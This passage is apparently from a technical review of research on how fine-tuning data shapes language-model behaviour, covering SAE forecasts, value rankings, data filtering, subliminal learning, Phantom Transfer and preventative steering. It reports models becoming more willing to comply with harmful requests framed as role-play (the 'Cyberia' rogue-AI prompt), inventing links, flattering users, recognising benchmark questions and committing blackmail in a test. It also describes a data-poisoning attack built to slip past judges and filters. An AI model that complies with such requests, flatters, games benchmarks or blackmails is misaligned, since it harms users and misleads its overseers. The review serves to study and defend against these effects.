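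Suppose a cluster has four features, and in one pair, three are active only in the chosen response and one only in the rejected response. Then u = (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 for that pair. Suppose also that u averages 0.10 over a group of 400 pairs and 0.02 over the roughly 246,000 pairs outside it, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both. Then Δ = 0.08, z is about 4 and d is 0.2. If the group had 1,600 pairs, z would double to about 8 but d would still be 0.2. A very large group can therefore have a large z even when the difference is trivial, which is why Bhalla and colleagues rank by the size of Δ.

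Subtracting the outside average removes effects that aren't specific to one group. For example, if chosen responses are generally longer, many features will be more active in them in every group. But a concept favoured equally in every group also gets a Δ near zero, even though DPO would teach it, so a developer would also need to check the plain difference between chosen and rejected responses.

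A second version of the procedure starts from the prompts. It selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly activate a cluster of prompt features, then tests how the chosen responses in those pairs differ from the rejected ones. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice. For either dataset, the first version might show only that refusals are more common among chosen responses.

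### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To check the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and gave prompts from Dolci to the model before and after training. They measured how the activity of each feature cluster changed, then plotted these changes against the chosen-minus-rejected differences in the training data. The forecast accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9). For the version that starts from prompts, R² was 0.58. They expected this lower figure because a typical prompt cluster covers only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, and may be too rare to change the model noticeably.

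An R² of 0.9 is strong for a forecast made without training, but it applies to changes in SAE features, which users may not notice. It also comes from one model, on prompts from the dataset the model trained on. If R² is the squared correlation, as is usual for this kind of plot, halving every actual change would leave it at 0.9. The result therefore supports forecasts of which concepts will rise or fall and which will change most, but not of how much a behaviour will change.

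Goodfire, the researchers' company, has a commercial interest in the method. Its announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), says the company is building the method into Silico, a platform it markets to people who train models. It claims the method can "accurately predict which behaviors RL will amplify or suppress" and cites the 0.9 figure. But the experiments used DPO, and most of the surprising behaviors it describes came from the version with an R² of 0.58. Goodfire also argues that a language model reading the data could only guess what training will teach. That may be true, but the plots behind these figures don't compare the method with such a model.

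As further validation, Goodfire cites a test in which the researchers trained a model to bring up goblins. They altered about 5% of the training data so that the chosen responses mentioned goblins, and the model then did so in about half its answers. Goodfire says the method found and removed this habit, but the paper describes only the removal, which used a goblin direction the researchers had built deliberately. The test therefore shows that they could suppress a habit they already knew about, which is easier than discovering one.

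### What Dolci taught

The most serious discovery was that, in some groups of pairs, the chosen responses complied with unsafe requests that the rejected responses refused. Many of these requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. In one pair, the chosen response complies with a prompt that describes a lawless world called "Cyberia" and tells the model to act as a rogue AI and find a dealer for a certain substance.

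As predicted, the model complied with more harmful requests after DPO. Bhalla and colleagues saw the same change in OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the Tulu 3 preference data. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous. So DPO seems to have made them less inclined to refuse in general, not just worse at recognising danger.

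The version that starts from prompts turned up narrower problems:

- When people asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model gave many more web links after DPO. The researchers checked the links by hand and found that almost all of them were invented.
- When people asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, the model praised them. Before DPO, it had answered in a neutral, factual way.
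- The model became better at naming the benchmark that a test question came from, which makes its scores on those benchmarks harder to trust.
- The model wrote enthusiastically when asked for a peculiar kind of fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. In the training pairs, the chosen response wrote the scene and the rejected one politely declined.

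A general test can miss an effect like the physics result. Goodfire had expected DPO to increase sycophancy overall, but scores on standard sycophancy tests barely changed. The model was already quite sycophantic after SFT, and Goodfire found few clearly sycophantic pairs outside the physics cluster. The small change in scores is hard to reconcile with the report that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, although the tests may have measured different kinds of sycophancy.

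For the physics and fan-fiction cases, the researchers wrote new prompts modelled on the cluster and had GPT-5.5 score the answers, so the evidence doesn't come only from the SAE. But they call the behaviours they report some of the "most interesting and egregious", and a developer reading through the list can't tell from four successes how many other highly ranked clusters led to no visible change. The forecasts also cover only the preference data. Removing matching pairs did not fully stop the fan fiction from increasing, possibly because the SFT data contained a much larger cluster of the same kind.

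### Forecasting the order of 265 values

The forecast in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), a short paper by Sun, Conmy and Engels, concerns a model's values. These are general considerations, such as "playfulness & humor" or "mental health sensitivity", that affect how it answers subjective questions. The test they used has 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. A judge compares the model's answer with 14 example responses that range from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value, and the value that the answer favours more wins. The researchers then gave each value a score s chosen to fit the results of these contests:

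p(value j beats value k) = σ(s_j − s_k)

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore describe a ranking, in which a value can drop because others have risen.

In OLMo 3 7B, the ranking changed most during SFT and DPO. SFT raised safety-related values and DPO lowered them again, as Bhalla and colleagues also found. Reinforcement learning afterwards changed little, perhaps because it used only tasks with checkable answers.

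To forecast the changes, Sun and colleagues computed a vector dᵢ for each training example. For DPO, it is the same difference between chosen and rejected activations that Xiao and Aranguri used. For SFT, it is the difference between the training response and the model's own response. They also derived a direction v_k for each value from the test's example responses. The forecast is the average projection over the n training examples:

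predicted change in value k = (1/n) Σ dᵢ · v_k

The score for trait k equals d̄ · v_k, where d̄ is the average of the difference vectors and v_k is the trait's direction, so the method reduces the dataset to a single vector. Suppose d̄ = (1, 0.5), the direction for playfulness is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for caution is (−0.8, 0.6). Playfulness scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 and caution scores −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, so playfulness should increase relative to caution.

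For OLMo 3's DPO stage, the predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

The method forecasts only this order. A value direction may include a generic component that almost any training data would project onto, so a positive number doesn't mean that the value will rise. The method also doesn't predict how large the changes will be. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on three of the datasets that cause emergent misalignment, the forecasts didn't show how openly misaligned the models would become.

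Using 1% of a dataset gave similar and stable forecasts. For a dataset as large as Dolci, that would be about 2,600 pairs, which is plenty for estimating an average if most of the data teaches the same thing. It would be a poor way to find the fish stories, because a cluster that makes up 0.1% of the data has only a thousandth of the weight in the average, and a 1% sample would contain only two or three of its pairs.

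### Activations compared with text embeddings

A forecast from activations is useful only if it beats simpler ones, so Sun and colleagues repeated the calculation with text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. A separate model produces them, so they contain no information about the model that will be trained. Activations gave better forecasts than embeddings for DPO but worse ones for SFT. The simpler method may therefore be the better choice for an ordinary SFT run on varied data.

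Training OLMo on a dataset of buggy code lowered some of its safety-related values, as earlier work on emergent misalignment would suggest. Embeddings of the texts, which are about programming, did not usefully predict this change. Predictions from activations correlated moderately with it, presumably because the model already associates bad code with other kinds of bad behaviour. This is only one dataset, but it is the kind of case where a developer would most want a warning.

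A larger test also favoured activations. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four OLMo and Qwen base models on 49 of the values, one value at a time, using both SFT and DPO, and measured how each training run affected the other values as a share of the possible change. For example, a model that followed a value in 60% of conflicts before training and 80% afterwards had made half the possible gain, so it scored 0.5.

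One way to forecast the effects of training is to assume that training on one value will also strengthen values with similar vectors. This doesn't use the training data. Forecasts based on embeddings of the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the results, while the best methods based on activations reached 0.45. Embedding examples of the behaviour instead did much better than embedding descriptions, though still worse than using activations, so part of the failure came from the use of descriptions rather than the use of text.

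Even 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The best possible forecast of this type could have reached about 0.89 rather than 1, because the similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

### How refusal complicates the result

The correlation of 0.741 covers 265 values, but they did not change independently. For some values, the example responses that show the strongest support are mostly refusals. For instance, a model can respect intellectual property rights by declining to reproduce a protected text. If DPO makes a model less likely to refuse, all such values fall together. A method that detected only the change in refusal could put most of the 265 values in roughly the right order.

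Sun and colleagues measured this by giving every value a refusal score, the share of refusals among the example responses that most support it. They concluded that most of the change during DPO came from OLMo becoming less likely to refuse, and that their method was probably detecting that simpler change. Refusal also explains much of how other companies' models rank values. The correlation between rankings and refusal scores was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

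They tried to remove the influence of refusals by writing new questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, with example responses without refusals. Changes in the values still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly. A model that becomes less careful about dangerous requests may also become less careful in other ways, so removing refusals from the test doesn't separate the values.

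In some cases, the method did more than detect refusal, and its forecasts matched the changes better than the refusal scores did. It also forecast whether refusal would rise or fall, which the refusal scores can't do because they are the same for every dataset. But a developer who only wants to know whether a dataset will make a model refuse less could measure one refusal direction and skip the other 264.

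Other experiments exposed weaknesses in the formula itself. In HH-Harmless, a dataset of human preferences about harmlessness, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the formula predicted that DPO would make OLMo safer. Instead, OLMo became less safe. The chosen responses were still much less safe than what OLMo would have written. Suppose the rejected response scores 1 for safety, the chosen one 3 and the model's own 8. The formula for DPO uses only the +2 difference between the chosen and rejected responses, and leaves out the −5 difference between the chosen response and the model's own.

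The formula also implies that swapping the chosen and rejected labels should exactly reverse the effect, because it turns d̄ into −d̄. When Sun and colleagues swapped the labels on 16,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the model's values changed more, and more predictably, than they had with the original labels. Making the model safer was apparently easier than undoing the caution it had learned during SFT, a difference that an average of the data can't represent.

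Sun and colleagues call their results "somewhat inconclusive," which seems fair, and suspect that their approximations were too simple. The forecasts were generally better than chance, but the best method varied with the type of training, and one common factor may explain much of the success.

### Forecasting the size of a change

An earlier attempt did try to forecast how large a change would be. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged the activations at the last token of each training example, added a multiple of this average to the untrained model's activations, and asked the model questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" In effect, they used the dataset as a steering vector:

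h' = h + α h̄_data

They tested this on data that looked harmless but carried hidden preferences. People and language models had already screened the data and removed anything visibly related to the favoured animal, person or place. GPT-4o found no sign of the preferences when it read the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite:

| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
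|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but is far too small, and the New York forecast has the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference also cut New York's share, to 0.8%, so fine-tuning had some side effect that the average activation didn't capture.

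The forecasts also depend on α. With four training examples, the forecast for Reagan was 15.6% at α = 1, 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the model's text broke down. Wang, Xu and colleagues report the best result over a range of values, but a developer who hasn't trained the model has no results to show which value is best. The developer would also need to suspect a preference for pandas before asking about animals. The method is faster than fine-tuning, though, taking about 450 seconds for the panda data compared with 2,519 seconds.

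### Predicting which questions will draw harmful answers

Misalignment varies from question to question, which a dataset's average effect doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on insecure code and scored its answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100. Its answers to a question about how to make a quick buck averaged 74 with one prompt format and 97 with another. They examined whether the original model's activations on a question could predict the fine-tuned model's score on it.

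The researchers took the activation aᵢ for each question, without any answer, and projected it onto 150 random directions rⱼ. They used the squared projections, (aᵢ · rⱼ)², as inputs to a lasso regression, a linear model that sets the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. They tested three combinations of model, training data and questions. One used 1,414 ordinary user questions, and the other two used 320 questions designed to reveal harmful behaviour.

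The regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 points for guessing the average every time. The researchers also shuffled the scores and refitted the regression 200 times, and it never did as well. Activations from the pretrained model, before any chat training, worked about as well as those from the chat model. Some questions therefore seem more vulnerable than others before the model is trained on the harmful data.

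The regression forecasts the size of the effect on each question only in a limited sense, because it was fitted to scores that Zhang and colleagues had measured after fine-tuning. Once a developer has trained the model and tested it on some questions, the regression can estimate the scores for the others. It can't be used to judge whether a new dataset is harmful, because none of its inputs describe the dataset. In these experiments, different narrow datasets produced different patterns of scores, so the original model alone doesn't determine them. The distance measure that Li, Dai and colleagues used is closer to a forecast, since it compares each question with the training prompts and needs no scores from a trained model.

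The effect of a dataset also depends on the amount of training. In most of the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models became more misaligned as their loss on the training data fell, and changing the learning-rate schedule didn't make them much less misaligned at the same loss. A dataset that does little harm in a short run can therefore do a lot in a long one. Predicting the size of the effect requires specifying how thoroughly the model will learn the data, which neither the dataset nor the original model determines.

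## Ordinary assistant behaviours in OLMo 3 that filtering did not remove

Rosser and Lee tried to remove unwanted behaviours from OLMo 3 by deleting the highest-scoring SFT examples for each behaviour and retraining. For most behaviours, this did no better than deleting examples at random. Filtering worked fairly well on OLMo 2's preference data, where removing 8% of the pairs cut one harmful behaviour by 63%.

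### Seven behaviours and four ways to score examples

They started with the pre-SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B and trained a rank-64 LoRA on a 1% sample of its SFT data, about 25,000 examples. This took so little compute that they could repeat it for every filter. They then chose seven behaviours that were more common after SFT: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting something else.

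They scored every example for each behaviour in four ways:

- Influence functions, approximated with EK-FAC, estimated the example's effect on the behaviour.
- An activation method averaged how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour, which gave a unit direction v. Each example x then scored v · [h_after(x) − h_before(x)].
- A probe learned to separate responses that OLMo 3 32B wrote to show the behaviour strongly from responses it wrote to avoid it. The score was w · (h(x) − μ) / ‖w‖, where μ is the average activation over the training data.
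- Gemini 3 Flash read the example and rated it from −5 to 5.

The probe ranks examples in the same order as a vector filter that uses w as its direction, because μ is the same for every example. Rosser and Lee did not test projection difference.

### A test with planted financial advice

To check that the methods could work at all, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on the mixture made the model misaligned, while training on ordinary chats did not. They removed half of the mixture according to each ranking, retrained, and sampled 100 answers to each of the standard eight questions:

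| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Share of the financial advice removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97% | 0% |
| True source of each example | 100% | 0% |

Removing examples at random left the proportion of bad advice in the training data unchanged, so the drop to 13.9% probably comes from training on less data. EK-FAC's further improvement of 1.8 percentage points is about as large as chance could produce with 800 answers per model. The probe did much better, although a quarter of the examples it left in were still bad advice.

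The judge beat every method that uses the model's internals. But risky financial advice is easy for a language model to recognise, and it made up half the dataset. The test therefore shows that these methods can remove a behaviour when its cause is concentrated in one recognisable kind of example.

### Filtering the real data

Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples for each behaviour from the SFT data, and then the top 25%. Only refusal fell clearly more than after random removal. The probe and the judge worked best for refusal, and the probe used much less compute.

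Removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, which is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". This may be partly because the judge's instructions were to look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. But the judge used almost the same instructions in the financial test, and the other methods also failed here.

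One filter, which removed the probe's top examples for ethical frameworks, did produce a model that cited such frameworks less. But that model also scored like the model before SFT on every other behaviour, so the training run had apparently failed to turn it into an assistant.

Rosser and Lee also trained the starting model on only coding problems. The model still leaned liberal and presented both sides of issues. It used bold text and validated feelings less than the model trained on the full sample, and it refused no more than before training. When they added the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked in the top 25% for refusal, the model began to refuse. Unlike most of the other behaviours, refusal therefore seems to depend on particular examples.

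They then tried editing the data instead of deleting it. They stripped out the asterisks that mark bold text, but the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before.

The claim about bold text is unsettled, because a commenter who attempted a quick replication found that removing bold from the right examples, beyond the coding data, did help. The replication's starting model already used bold in 69% of its answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The commenter thought different test questions might explain this gap and warned that the replication could contain subtle errors.

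### Taught by all the data, or already in the model

The failures have two main explanations. SFT may teach the behaviours through weak signals spread across the whole dataset, so that any large sample contains enough of these signals to teach them. Or the model may already associate the behaviours with an assistant character, and almost any SFT data may be enough to make the model adopt that character.

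The second explanation is plausible for OLMo 3. Before SFT, Ai2 trained it on 100 billion tokens that concentrated on maths, code, instruction-following and written reasoning. At that stage it rarely behaved like an assistant, and only 14.5% of its answers passed a lenient test for being usable as an assistant's reply. After the low-compute SFT run, 49% passed. Some of the measured rise in a behaviour may therefore just reflect the model answering the question at all.

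Rosser and Lee checked this by starting the untrained model's reasoning with "Okay," which is how its reasoning often begins anyway. For some behaviours, this closed the whole gap with the fine-tuned model. A gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings, the same three behaviours that coding data brought out less. In another test, they cut off a response just before the behaviour appeared and had both models continue it. Only refusal and validating feelings still looked like behaviours SFT had taught.

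The assistant character can't explain every case where filtering failed. SFT seems to have taught the model to validate feelings, yet filtering did not remove this behaviour. Filtering it worked somewhat better when the researchers started from an earlier version of OLMo 3 that had not yet been trained on reasoning and instructions. But models that showed less of a behaviour were often also worse assistants.

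Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a more direct test, in which Gemini 3 Flash was trained on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data with answers from different teacher models. After training on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, it doubted that the year was really 2026 and committed blackmail in a contrived test scenario. It mostly did neither after training on the original OLMo answers, which other companies' models had written, so Gemini's pretraining alone had not fixed these traits.

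The researchers then looked for small groups of prompts responsible for each trait. For confusion about the date, they took the 734 prompts where either teacher's answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with the 540 prompts that involved role-play. Without the clearest examples, the model seems to infer the behaviour from the rest of Gemini's answers, whereas OLMo's answers to the same prompts seem to teach it something else. The researchers call the results preliminary and can't tell whether the remaining examples contain mild versions of the trait or suggest a persona that has it.

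### Subliminal learning

Sometimes the remaining examples contain no visible version of the trait, as when a preference for cats passed from one model to another through number sequences. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their main experiment, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano was trained on numbers generated by another copy that preferred owls. It then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

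Misalignment spreads in the same way. Cloud and colleagues took a GPT-4.1 model that was misaligned after training on insecure code and had it write number sequences. They removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A GPT-4.1 model trained on the rest gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control models. In a more realistic version, the misaligned model solved school maths problems, and the researchers discarded the 56% of its solutions that had a wrong answer or that a judge flagged for any hint of misalignment. A model trained on the remaining solutions still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

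They also proved a theorem that helps explain why deleting examples may not help. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training has moved the teacher by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output on some prompt with respect to its weights, so that the teacher's output has changed by about J Δ_T. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to match that output, with squared error as the loss, it moves by Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T. Then

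Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

In this idealised case, every example pushes the student towards the teacher or has no effect, whatever the prompt is about. For instance, if Δ_T = (1, 2) and J = (3, −1), the output changes by 3 − 2 = 1. The student moves along (3, −1), and the dot product with (1, 2) is 1, which is positive, so the student moves towards the teacher. Deleting some examples can therefore weaken the push but can't reverse it.

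The argument fails if the two models start with different weights. Most of the pairs of different models that Cloud and colleagues tried did not pass on preferences to each other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did, and they reportedly share starting weights.

### Scoring data that carries a hidden trait

In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients could identify the number sequences responsible for subliminal learning. They ranked the examples, trained separate students on the highest and lowest tenths, and compared the students' preferences. Ranking whole examples worked fairly well in Qwen2.5-3B and weakly in Llama-3.2-1B. In OLMo 3 7B, it hardly worked at all, except for the preference for dogs.

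Scores for individual tokens were more useful. EK-FAC found at least some signal in every case, but it usually did worse than a method that picks out divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. Finding those tokens requires several alternative teachers, which a developer with a suspicious dataset wouldn't have. Weckbecker and colleagues mention projection onto a trait direction as a less demanding option but did not test it.

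The closest test of that option is in Hadley and Gultepe's *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). They steered Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with animal vectors and had the steered models write numbers. They ran 512 examples from each dataset through the unmodified model, averaged the activations, and subtracted the average for numbers the unmodified model had written. This is in effect a projection difference averaged over a dataset.

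The resulting difference had no detectable relationship to the animal vector, even though that vector had produced the data, and steering with the difference didn't change the model's favourite animal. Average gradients did point towards the right animal in Gemma and, less clearly, in Llama. When the teacher's preference came from a system prompt, neither activations nor gradients revealed it.

This is a serious problem for activation scores, though perhaps not a universal one. Wang, Xu and colleagues raised a model's preference for pandas by steering it with the average activation of a dataset that carried the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports steering the untrained model with a vector built from the teacher's system prompt. The strength of the effect predicted which of 16 animal preferences a student would learn, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen.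 It was also predictive in Llama and OLMo 3. But this method requires knowing the teacher's prompt, and it doesn't identify which examples to remove.

Another approach is to recover the trait from the dataset as a whole. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt s that makes the training responses most probable:

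minimise −Σ log p(y | x, s)

If a prompted copy of the model wrote the data, the prompt it used should give the lowest expected loss on that data. The method first learns a prompt made of vectors instead of words. The model then puts this prompt into words, and the method keeps the sentences that best fit the data. On number sequences, it identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also identified the animal for some datasets that did not change the student's preference, so a positive result doesn't always mean that training would pass on the trait.

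Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in weight changes. They train copies of a model on several tasks whose answers come from one teacher, and look for a change that is nearly the same every time. Roughly, they score each direction by dividing its average change by the variance. Suppose three tasks move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along one direction and by 2, 4 and 6 along another. The first direction has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.02, so it scores 50. The second has a larger average, 4, but a variance of 2.67, so it scores only 1.5. Amplifying the highest-scoring direction made the model mention the hidden favourite animal on unrelated topics, and removing it suppressed the preference with little effect on the tasks. The method needs several training runs and could miss a trait that some tasks transmit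 much more strongly than others.

### Phantom Transfer

Number sequences are unusual training data for a chatbot, and using a different base model usually prevents the transfer. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack with neither limitation. They told Gemma 3 12B to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer ordinary instructions concisely. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target or that a judge found even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers seemed unusual only in being short, but training on them passed the preference on to GPT-4.1, OLMo 2 and other models.

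The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target as its favourite after Draganov and colleagues applied different defences to the data:

| Defence | Reagan | UK | Catholicism | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a random 10% | 78% | 36% | 66% | 59% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 30% | 56% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 36% | 72% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 36% | 56% | 57% |
| Judge told exactly how the attack works | 68% | 32% | 46% | 55% |
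| Rewording of every answer by another model | 24% | 52% | 32% | 22% |

The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. SPECTRE and the methods from 2018 look for a minority of examples that stands out, so they were unlikely to work on these datasets, where every example came from the biased teacher. They also used representations from a separate sentence-embedding model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trait direction in the student's own activations would have detected the preference.

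The answers may carry faint cues in their wording that such a direction could detect. This would explain why open-ended prompts transmitted the preference much better than prompts with few reasonable answers, and why the preference transferred between unrelated models. One answer that the informed judge removed from the pro-British data consoled a grieving pet owner with "Oh, love, how dreadful."

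### Correcting examples instead of deleting them

If deletion fails because the remaining data fills the gap, a better answer to the same prompt might succeed. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared the two on fixed sets of examples. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, which produced 28.5% misaligned answers. He then chose some of the bad advice at random and either deleted it or had a language model replace it with correct advice:

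| Share of the bad advice changed | Misalignment after deletion | Misalignment after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, since each figure averages only three training runs. At 25% and 50%, correction was clearly better. It was also better in a Gemma model and with risky financial advice, and it improved the quality of answers to new medical questions.

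The comparison somewhat favours correction because Epifano kept the number of training steps the same. After he deleted a quarter of the bad advice, the remaining examples were repeated, and bad advice still made up 43% of the examples used in training, compared with 37.5% after correction. He also tried replacing the same quarter with correct answers to new medical questions, which also lowered the bad share to 37.5%. Misalignment was then 23.1%, about halfway between the results for deletion and correction. So roughly half of correction's advantage seems to come from having more good medical advice in the data, whichever questions it answers. Correcting the answers to the original questions may add the rest, but that difference was clear in only one of two sets of runs.

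The content of the replacements also seems to matter, since rewording a tenth of the bad advice while keeping its errors left misalignment at 29.6%. A developer doesn't need an elaborate method to choose what to correct. When Epifano corrected the quarter that a judge rated most harmful instead of a random quarter, misalignment fell by a further 3.5 percentage points. In a smaller test, the judge's choices also worked better than those of his attribution method, which took far more compute.

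Misalignment can also be reduced after training. A short extra round of training on corrected medical answers cut it from 28.5% to 2.4%, while the same amount of ordinary chat cut it to 14.9%. Correct answers to other medical questions cut it to 2.5%. These rates come from a fixed set of questions, and the models may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data, as Dubiński and colleagues found after mixing in harmless examples.

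A hidden trait leaves no visible error to correct. Rewording the Phantom Transfer data weakened most of the preferences but did not eliminate them. A developer could discard the suspicious answers and have an unrelated model answer every prompt again, much as Google DeepMind did with the OLMo prompts. But in those experiments, the students' rates of blackmail and date confusion tended to follow those of the model that wrote the answers, so the developer would need to check the new teacher too.

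## Adding a trait direction during fine-tuning to prevent the trait

Deleting or correcting examples requires knowing which ones to change. Preventative steering, which the developers of persona vectors also proposed, leaves the dataset alone. It adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and stops when training ends:

during training: h' = h + αv

afterwards: h' = h

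To keep a model from becoming malicious, the developer shifts its activations toward malice during fine-tuning. In most of these experiments, the direction v is the raw difference between average activations with and without the trait. It isn't scaled to unit length, so a coefficient α of 1 adds the full difference.

### Why adding a trait can keep it out of the weights

Training changes the weights to reduce whatever error remains. If the added vector already makes malicious responses likely, the weights have less reason to learn malice. Suppose the training data fits best when the activations have a trait score of 3, and the model starts at 0. Let w be the score that the weights supply and α the score that the vector supplies. A simple loss is

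L = ½(w + α − 3)²,  dL/dw = w + α − 3

Without steering, training raises w to 3. If the vector supplies 3, the gradient is zero from the start, so w stays at 0, and the score returns to 0 when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies 1, training raises w to only 2. If it supplies 5, training lowers w to −2, and the finished model is further from the trait than the original model was.

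*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) looked for these effects in Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on 4,681 malicious responses. A judge scored the model's answers for malice from 0 to 100. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 0 to about 92. Steering at layer 20 held it to 33 with a coefficient of 2 and to 3 with a coefficient of 9.

They also measured which way the first training steps would push the activations. Without steering, the push had an average cosine similarity of 0.012 with the malice vector. Adding the malice vector with a coefficient of 2 changed this to −0.021, so the training data pushed the model away from malice, as in the toy case where the vector supplies 5. A random vector of the same length didn't reverse the push along the malice direction.

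The toy calculation also implies that w ends at 3 − α wherever it starts, so steering should remove a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues tested this on a model that already scored 92 by continuing to train it on the same malicious data. Steering with a coefficient of 2 lowered its score by 61 points compared with unsteered training. For both models and every coefficient they tried, the reduction was within 3 points of what the same coefficient prevented in a fresh model.

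After steered training, the model's activations projected 7.0 lower onto the malice vector than the original model's, yet it scored 33 for malice and the original scored 0. It had apparently learned some malice by another route. A more direct test supports this. When the researchers removed the gradient's component along the malice direction at every layer, without steering, the model still learned to be malicious, scoring 89.6 compared with 90.0 without the removal. The direction of the push did matter a great deal. The score was 0.5 when they forced that component to push away from malice, and 97.7 when they forced it towards malice while training on harmless data.

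Another possible explanation is that the model learns to be malicious only when the vector is present, as if the vector were a backdoor trigger. If so, any vector should work, but a random vector left 98% of the malice in place and a sycophancy vector of the same length left 95%. These results count against this as the main explanation. Context does play some part, since changing the system prompt at test time lowered the steered model's score from 33 to 5 but the unsteered model's by only 7 points. A developer who tested only with the new prompt would have missed most of the remaining malice.

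### Choosing the coefficient

In the toy example, the ideal coefficient is the one that gives the lowest loss before training, since the gradient along v is zero there. The same relation holds in a real model. When the vector is added at every token t,

dL/dα = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v

so the loss reaches its lowest point along v where the total push changes direction. For the malicious data, this happened at a coefficient of about 0.75. But training with a coefficient of 1 still gave a malice score of 63. Good protection required a coefficient so large that it made the training data harder to predict, not easier.

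Large coefficients can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious responses in capital letters and checked whether the model could learn the capitals without the malice:

| Coefficient | Malice score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

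A coefficient of 2 removed about two thirds of the malice but also about two fifths of the capitals, and the stronger settings removed most of the capitals. Every response in this dataset had both malice and capitals, so the model may have learned them as features of one character. The method could also block a useful skill that appears only in bad examples.

### Adding during training or subtracting afterwards

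A developer could instead train normally and subtract the vector whenever the model generates text. In the toy example, subtracting 3 from a trained score of 3 also gives 0. But the weights still contain the trait, and the subtraction applies to every answer, including those where the trait was never active, so an activation that would have scored 0 scores −3.

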